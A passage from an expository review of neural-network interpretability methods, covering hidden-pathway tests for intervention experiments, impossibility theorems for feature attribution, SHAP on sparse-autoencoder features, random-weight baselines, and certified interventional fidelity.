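Other differences mislead because they activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive in ordinary runs. Grant and colleagues construct a network that adds the outputs of three ReLU units into a score, with a positive score meaning class A. The two natural A inputs score 0.25 and 0.5, all from the first and second units. The third unit is 0 for every natural input. To make the network classify a B input as A, an experimenter adds the average difference between the classes' hidden values to that input's hidden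 values. For one of the two B inputs, this raises the score from 0 to 0.5, the same as a natural A input's, but the whole score comes from the third unit. An experimenter who checked only the network's answer would wrongly think she had found how it recognises A.

The same intervention can have effects that appear only in other contexts. An extended version of this network has another input that represents the context. When this input is 0.9, the altered network outputs a third class, C, although the unaltered network never outputs C for any context value below 1. Testing every possible context is infeasible, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing an intervention in several contexts and reporting how far it moves the network from its natural states.

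They also propose a remedy for distributed alignment search. While the program learns its rotation, a penalty pulls each altered state towards the average of natural states that have the intended values. For example, if the intervention should produce "first pair equal, second pair different", the target is the average state for such inputs. In an artificial task with ten classes, training with this penalty instead of the usual objective reduced the measured distance between altered and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, while interchange accuracy stayed above 99%. The resulting rotation also worked better on classes it had not been trained on. In a language model with seven billion parameters, adding a small penalty to the usual objective reduced the distance without reducing accuracy.

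The remedy reduces both harmless and misleading differences, and Grant and colleagues had no general method for telling them apart. They acknowledge that a smaller distance does not rule out an active hidden pathway.

### Testing for hidden pathways

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made the problem testable by adding hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to seven billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Each prompt made the model choose between a singular and a plural verb, or between "he" and "she". After each intervention that produced the intended answer, Liu and Chen switched the pathways off. If the answer changed, the intervention had worked through the wrong mechanism.

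Across about 1.4 million interventions, distance from the natural states was a poor indicator that an intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. On the pronoun task, these wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to the natural states than genuine successes were, according to two common distance measures. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the decision through a hidden pathway, while a genuine change often has to be larger.

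This is a problem for software that relies on distance. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score other models' answers, flags altered states that are far from the natural ones. It classifies a flagged state as a probable false result if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference. But an intervention on the right variable should also have a large effect, so this rule could reject genuine findings. In Liu and Chen's experiments, the library's distance measure was better than chance on some tasks and worse on others.

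Liu and Chen propose examining later layers instead. Their test repeats the run while keeping each later neuron within the range seen in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the preference for that answer disappears. The test worked well when a pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, but was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

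The results also give reason for caution about causal abstraction. When distributed alignment search was trained on models with the more visible kinds of pathway, between 81% and 100% of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly through those pathways. In these models, high interchange accuracy was almost no evidence about how the model normally chose a pronoun. On GPT-2, a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers reduced the share of successes that came mainly through those pathways from nearly all to under 5%.

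These pathways were artificial, so they do not show how often the problem occurs naturally. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range. This is reassuring about only one kind of pathway, because when Liu and Chen applied the same check to the pathways they had added, it caught at least 80% of the visible ones but almost none of those that worked through unusual combinations. They also found a possible natural case in Qwen2.5-7B. After they barred the search from its usual directions, 49 of its 154 successes on the verb task depended on neurons outside their usual range.

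### Ablations that stay within reachable states

The input-changing experiments in *The Tangled Web They Weave* use a method called coherent counterfactual ablation. To switch off a chosen group of units, the program does the following:

1. It finds the smallest change to the input that would lower the active units in the group at equal rates.
2. It moves the input a short distance in that direction and runs the unaltered network again.
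3. It repeats this until every unit in the group is at zero, and records how the other units changed along the way.

Using this method to switch off H₂ in the XOR network at (1, 1) moves the input to (½, ½), which gives H₁ = 1, H₂ = 0 and Y = 1. The network can reach this state, but the input is unrealistic because (½, ½) is not one of the four inputs for which XOR is defined.

The method also cannot isolate the effect of H₂, because H₁ fell too. It cannot distinguish the real XOR network from its rivals either, because they all agree on every reachable state. Only unrealistic inputs such as (1, 0) distinguish f from g. Someone who rules out unreachable states and unrealistic inputs therefore cannot answer some questions about which part of the network does what.

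The experiments in *The Tangled Web They Weave* used small networks that assign points on a plane to one of four quadrants. In one hand-built network, each first-layer unit detects whether a coordinate is positive or negative, and each second-layer unit combines these signals to recognise a quadrant. The method correctly linked each quadrant's unit with its two detectors, but the links ran in both directions, even though a second-layer unit cannot affect the first layer. The backward links appeared because the program switched off the quadrant's unit by moving the input, which also changed the detectors. The links therefore show which units change together when the input changes, but not necessarily which unit affects which.

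Three established methods for finding a network's important connections can find only direct ones, which made up between 33% and 50% of the new method's links between pairs of units in the handcrafted networks. In 26 of 32 comparisons, the established method kept all of these direct links, which is good evidence that the new method's results include real connections. But untrained networks gave maps of similar size to trained ones, and for one design five of the 12 untrained maps were larger than the corresponding trained map, so a large map is not evidence that training produced the structure. The number of groups to test also grows very quickly, which limits the new method to small networks for now.

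### Choosing interventions for a purpose

For a given purpose, the dispute often depends on facts people can check. An auditor who wants to know whether a bank currently refuses more women than men can compare its decisions about real applicants. If she wants to know whether the network uses the gender field, she has to change that field and leave the others alone. She can start with applicants for whom both versions of the form are realistic. If the network's output changes for them, she has shown that it uses the field without relying on any disputed inputs. If the output stays the same, the network might still use the field for other applicants.

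An engineer deciding whether to keep the network needs to know which inputs could occur in future. If the bank plans to lend to people paid in cash, the engineer needs to test (1, 0), however rare it was in the past. A clerk's typing error could also produce it. If the bank's form makes (1, 0) impossible to submit, the difference between f and g does not affect applicants.

Researchers often intervene on a network's internal states to test a claim about its mechanism. To show that H₂ lowers Y when H₁ stays fixed, a researcher has to create an unreachable state, and the result is valid because the equation for Y still applies there. To show that a language model normally uses some internal variable, she also needs evidence that her intervention did not work through a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen allow that an unusual mechanism may be acceptable if she only wants to control the model's output.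 She would still have to test the intervention in the contexts where she plans to use it.

Researchers also have to report exactly how they intervened. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that the results of such experiments depend on the replacement value, the measure of the effect and the inputs used for comparison, and that researchers often leave these choices implicit. For example, "ablating H₂" at (1, 1) in the XOR network could mean setting H₂ to zero (Y = 2), replacing it with its average over the four inputs (Y = 1.5), or changing the input to switch it off (Y = 1).

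## Whether explanations predict how a network responds to changes

Researchers can test an explanation by using it to predict how the network will respond to a change, then making the change. For example, if a bank tells an applicant that her income added three points to her estimated risk of default, they can test whether this predicts how a higher income would affect the estimate. Attributions have often predicted poorly in these tests, although some failures come from using a score to predict a different change from the one it measures.

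### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who wants to know how a model's output responds when one feature changes slightly from its current value. People use attribution scores this way. For example, researchers studying eligibility rules for cancer trials took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on survival.

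The theorems apply to methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the reference inputs.
- Linearity: if the network is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

Integrated gradients and marginal Shapley values have both properties.

A network with one input is enough to show the problem. Let the present value be 1 and the reference 0. Completeness then fixes the score at f(1) − f(0), whichever method we use. Compare three networks:

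rising: f(x) = ReLU(x)

flat: f(x) = 1.25·ReLU(x) − 1.25·ReLU(x − 0.8)

falling: f(x) = 1.5·ReLU(x) − 2.5·ReLU(x − 0.8).

| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 0.8 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.2 | Score at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Falling | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

All three networks have the same prediction and the same score, but a small increase in x raises the first network's output, leaves the second's unchanged and lowers the third's. We can also change a network's score without changing its behaviour near x = 1. For example, if the third network's output started at 3 and fell to 1.2 at x = 0.8, its score would be −2.

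Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a function can combine any local behaviour with any score. They keep the chosen behaviour near the feature's current value, attach a straight line outside that neighbourhood, and pick the slope that produces the score they want. For several features, they add one such function per feature, and linearity ensures that each feature keeps its own score.

This construction needs some reference inputs to lie outside the neighbourhood. It also needs a richness condition: the possible networks must include ones that combine the chosen local behaviour with straight lines elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models don't because their slope is the same everywhere.

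### What the comparison with guessing means

Suppose a user knows that the network is either the rising or the falling one, and has to say which from the score. Whatever rule she uses, she will answer "falling" with some probability p when the score is 1. She is then right with probability p if the network is falling and 1 − p if it is rising, and these add up to 1. The main theorem is the general version of this:

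specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Specificity is the lowest probability, across all networks with one behaviour, that a person using the explanation answers correctly. Sensitivity is the same measure for networks with the other behaviour. Someone who ignores the explanation and tosses a coin scores 0.5 on each, so the two add up to exactly 1.

This worst-case result shows that completeness and linearity cannot guarantee an advantage over guessing, but scores may still be informative about some networks. The causal reading of the score also still holds, because changing the input from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 in all three networks. However, that effect is not a sound basis for predicting what happens between 1 and 1.2.

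Gradients are not complete, and they distinguish the three networks, with values of 1, 0 and −1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably shows whether an output is sensitive to a small enough change, while complete and linear methods may not. But how small the change must be depends on the network, so their result does not guarantee that the gradient is reliable at a distance the user chose in advance.

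They also examine how often the sign of a score is misleading for simple functions of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Suppose n = 2 and x = 1, and the feature averages 0 and its square averages ½. The slope is then 2a − 1 and the score is a/2 − 1. When a is between ½ and 2, which happens about 29% of the time, the function is rising but its score is negative. The general result is an error rate between 25% and 50%, although the proof assumes that the feature averages zero, an assumption missing from the printed statement.

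### Experiments with trained networks

Training might favour networks for which attributions work better. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular records and three of images. For 20 test cases, they moved one feature at a time up or down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. They then checked if attributions could predict whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it did, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

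SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered inputs, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method performed close to random guessing on the images. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tabular data may be simpler, which would make a local slope a better guide to how the network responds to changes.

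However, the test of direction used a questionable rule, which predicted an increase whenever a feature's score was above some threshold. Even in a linear network, a marginal Shapley value is α(x − E[X]), so its sign depends on whether the feature is above or below average. If savings reduce estimated risk and an applicant has below-average savings, her score for savings is positive, but entering higher savings would reduce her estimated risk. Someone who knew the average could correct for this.

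Integrated gradients have the same problem when the reference is the average input, but not when it consists of each feature's lowest value, because x − x′ is then never negative. This may partly explain why the lowest-value reference generally did better in the experiments. The theorem avoids this objection because it covers every possible rule for reading the scores.

### Asking the network directly

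The theorems do not cover conditional Shapley values. Bilodeau and colleagues expect similar results for them but would need a different proof. The theorems also cover only the scores at one input. In the example with three networks, the scores at 1.1 would be 1.1, 1 and 0.9, which would distinguish the networks. But calculating these scores requires running each network at 1.1, which already gives its output there.

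Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this direct approach. Suppose that an output cannot change by more than its input does, and that a user wants to know whether raising a feature by up to 5% can change the output by 1% or more. If an increase in that range has this effect, the output must also differ from its present value at every point less than 1% away. Five runs, with the feature raised by 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, will therefore detect the change.

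The number of runs needed rises steeply when features change together. For ten pixels under similar conditions, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs on randomly chosen values would detect sensitivity more than 90% of the time, without ever reporting it falsely. These guarantees depend on a known limit on how fast the output can change, which is often hard to establish for a trained network. A bank can find the effect of one proposed change with a single run, without knowing this limit.

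The theorems undermine the use of an attribution to infer how a network would respond to a particular change that nobody has tested. They do not weaken counterfactual explanations such as "£45,000 would have been enough", because these report the result of an actual run of the network.

### Scores for the features of a sparse autoencoder

Researchers also use attributions to decide which internal features of a language model matter. They often find the features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained on the hidden values h at one layer. An encoder turns h into a much longer list of numbers a₁, a₂, …, nearly all of them zero for any one text, and a decoder uses the list to reconstruct h:

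h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + ….

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction in the layer. Researchers train the autoencoder to reconstruct h accurately with few nonzero numbers, hoping that each number will measure one recognisable concept.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether attributions identify the features that affect a model's behaviour. They used GPT-2 Small, a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features at its seventh layer, and short film reviews. The test had four steps:

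1. They trained two classifiers, called probes, to tell from the features whether a review was positive. A linear probe was right 76.1% of the time and a small neural network 73.5%.
2. They scored the features' contributions to each probe's output with SHAP, integrated gradients, and the gradient multiplied by the feature's distance from its average.
3. They changed one feature at a time inside GPT-2, either setting it to zero (ablation) or adding a fixed amount to it (steering).
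4. They measured how far each change shifted GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

The main comparison covers 116 steered features that the linear probe used and that were active in at least 5% of reviews. The importance column below gives the rank correlation between the absolute values of the features' scores and effects. The direction column gives the correlation between their signed values.

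| Probe | Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All three methods (identical) | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear | The probe's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Small network | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Small network | Integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Small network | Gradient × distance | 0.20 | −0.03 |

After correction for the number of tests, only the importance values of 0.26 and 0.28 and the direction value of 0.41 were statistically significant. In the small network, the three methods agreed much better with one another (correlations between 0.42 and 0.80). Agreement among attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that they have found the features that affect the model's output.

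These results do not show that SHAP misdescribed the probes. For the linear probe, SHAP gives exactly the effect on the probe's output of setting a feature to its present value instead of its average. But Xie and Al-Moubayed measured how the interventions affected GPT-2's choice of words rather than the probe's output, because researchers usually want to explain the language model. Even if the attribution is perfect, the correlation could therefore be weak because the probe uses a feature differently from GPT-2.

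The near-zero values for direction also have a simpler explanation. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's signed scores over 2,000 reviews. For the linear probe, this average equals

the feature's weight × (its mean in those reviews − its mean in 100 reference reviews).

Both groups are random samples from the same collection, so their means differ mostly by chance. The sign of the averaged score therefore depends largely on which sample contains more of the feature, and we should not expect it to predict the direction of an effect.

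Scores for individual sentences avoid this problem. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared them with the averaged scores by ablating features in 100 sentences. Among features active in a given sentence, the individual scores were no better than the averaged ones at ranking importance. They were better on direction, at 0.14 against −0.31, but 0.14 is a weak guide to what an ablation will do. When inactive features were included, the individual scores ranked importance much better, with a correlation of 0.41 against −0.27 for the linear probe. But many features with high average scores were inactive in a given sentence, and setting an inactive feature to zero does nothing.

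### Edited texts as a reference

Another way to test explanations is to change a concept in the text. For CEBaB, a 2022 benchmark, writers edited restaurant reviews to change one aspect of the meal, such as the food or the service. The difference between a network's outputs for the original and edited reviews serves as a reference effect. If the edit changed the food, an explanation of how food affects the network's rating should predict that difference.

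Xie and Al-Moubayed ran a simpler test of this kind on 100 pairs of sentences. They made some pairs by deleting the only word that expressed a positive or negative judgement, and others by adding a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions and 70% of the additions, so the measure of behaviour was informative but far from perfect.

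They then asked whether features whose values had changed got larger scores than features chosen at random. They used a measure called AUROC, the probability that a changed feature ranks above an unchanged one, which is 0.5 for guessing:

| Edit | SHAP for the sentence | Averaged SHAP | Probe weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word deleted | 0.520 | 0.509 | 0.503 |
| Clause added | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.610 |

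SHAP detected the traces of an added judgement fairly well but not those of a deleted one. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, so no single change is large enough to detect. The result also fits the earlier point that attributions often miss encoded absences.

The scores also correlated more strongly with the effects of ablating features in the edited sentence when the edit was an addition rather than a deletion. For SHAP scores calculated on the edited sentence, the correlation was 0.54 after an addition and 0.25 after a deletion. Part of this gap may be because an added clause is a larger edit than a deleted word.

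### Explanations of random networks

A convincing explanation may reflect the method more than the network's training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance.

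Saliency maps can still look plausible after a network's weights are randomized, and sparse autoencoders can find apparently meaningful features in untrained language models. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* found that causal abstraction can match an algorithm to an untrained network if the maps between them are flexible enough.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes comparing each finding with the results of the same method on B randomized copies of the network. The p-value is

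p = (1 + number of random copies that do at least as well) / (B + 1).

If three of 100 random copies match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Comparing a network with random copies can lead to a very different conclusion from comparing it with chance. Linear probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from every layer of BERT, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 random copies of the model. For parts of speech (such as noun and verb), probes on BERT did better than those on the random copies only at the middle layers.

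A similar test used the language model Pythia 160M and the latitude and longitude of named places. A probe explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates from the word representations that enter the model's first layer. After those representations had passed through layers with random weights, a probe still explained about 38%. Probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better than those on the random layers, so training improved the result, but by much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

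Copies of a network with random weights are a good comparison for claims about what the network has learned. They are less relevant to claims that changing an input changes the output, because inputs affect outputs in a random network too, and an attribution can describe those effects correctly. Even if a probe performs better on the trained network than on the random copies, this does not show that the network uses the information the probe found.

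*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also offers a general measure of how well an explanation e answers causal questions:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, the answer that e gives).

D measures the error, and the questions can include interventions. Interchange intervention accuracy is a special case, equal to 1 − L when the questions are interchanges and each wrong answer counts as 1. Several explanations may tie for the lowest L, as in the earlier network with two units that copy the input. If further questions do not break the tie, the paper recommends reporting all the tied explanations rather than whichever one the program found.

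### Certified interventional fidelity

When an explanation predicts 97% of the interventions in a test, the true rate may be higher or lower. Asiaee proposes a method, certified interventional fidelity, for attaching a margin of error to such results. The researcher first states the quantity of interest,

θ = E[Y(X, I)],

where X is an input drawn from a stated population, I is an intervention drawn from a stated distribution, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. For example, Y can be 1 when an explanation and the network disagree and 0 otherwise.

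If the researcher fixes the number of runs n in advance, a standard 95% interval extends √(ln 40 / (2n)) on either side of the observed average. A margin of five percentage points requires 738 runs. The interval is not valid if she keeps checking the results and stops when they look good, because each check is another chance for them to look good by luck.

Asiaee therefore uses intervals that remain valid however often someone looks. One version treats every possible value m of θ as the subject of a series of bets. The program starts with one unit of money for each m, and after every run it multiplies that money by

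1 + λ(Y − m),

where it has chosen the stake λ from earlier results. If m is the true value, the bets have no expected profit, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The program discards any m for which it does reach 20, and the remaining values form the interval. The interval narrows quickly when the results vary little.

One test compared a network that classifies handwritten digits with smaller versions that kept only some of the 512 units in a hidden layer. When interchange interventions swapped each kept unit with a probability of 10%, the best 256-unit version agreed with the original in 99.0% of tests. The betting method needed 64 runs to certify agreement of at least 90%, compared with 1,141 for a simpler method. When the probability of swapping was 50%, the same version agreed only 68.9% of the time, so a report of its fidelity needs to specify the interventions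 used.

Asiaee also tested circuits, groups of GPT-2 Small's attention heads that other researchers had linked to completing a sentence with the right name. Asiaee altered the sentence so that the model lost its preference for that name, then copied in the circuit's values from the original run. Circuits of three to 13 heads restored an average of 96% to 97% of the preference, so the ten additional heads in the largest circuit made little difference on this measure. The betting method certified a recovery of at least 90% after 102 runs for the 13-head circuit and 110 for the three-head one.

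A researcher can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to expose failures. The method gives less weight to the kinds she oversampled, so that the estimate doesn't become too pessimistic. In the experiments, concentrating on these interventions worked better for finding failures than for certifying high fidelity. In one certification case, it roughly doubled the number of runs needed.

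A certificate covers only the stated score, inputs and interventions. Asiaee accepts that a certificate cannot show whether the score measures the right thing or whether another explanation would do equally well. A circuit that restores the right answer through a hidden pathway could still get a high certified score.

### Matching a claim to its evidence

Many of these problems arise when researchers measure one quantity and make a claim about another. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that every interpretability study should state its estimand (the quantity that would answer its question), which interventions its claim concerns, and which alternative explanations its evidence cannot rule out.

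The main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a layer's hidden values predict refusal, that is evidence that someone can read refusal from that layer. It doesn't show that the layer produces refusals, because an earlier layer might affect both the hidden values and the refusals. If replacing the hidden values changes how often the model refuses, the layer has a causal effect on refusals for the tested prompts. That doesn't show that the layer is the only mechanism, or that the same change would work on new prompts designed to get around the refusals.

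Joshi and colleagues find similar gaps in the use of several common methods:

| Method | What researchers often want to claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | The features are the model's one true set of concepts | A few active features reconstruct the hidden values well |
| Automatic description of a feature | The feature stands for the concept in the description | The description predicts when the feature is active |
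| Circuit discovery | The circuit is a key part of how the model produces a behaviour | Ablating the circuit changes the behaviour on the tested prompts |

More data of the same kind may not close these gaps. If sentiment and topic always change together in a set of texts, a researcher can't learn from more such texts which hidden values represent sentiment alone. They would need texts in which one changes without the other.

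Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too strong for a deterministic network, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt with different hidden values and see whether the model now refuses. It is much harder to show that the change corresponds to a concept such as "harmfulness", or that it would have the same effect on another prompt.

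The explanation attributes three points of the applicant's estimated risk to her income. If this score is a marginal Shapley value, it estimates an average over many ways of setting her other entries, not the effect of entering a higher income and leaving the rest of her form unchanged.
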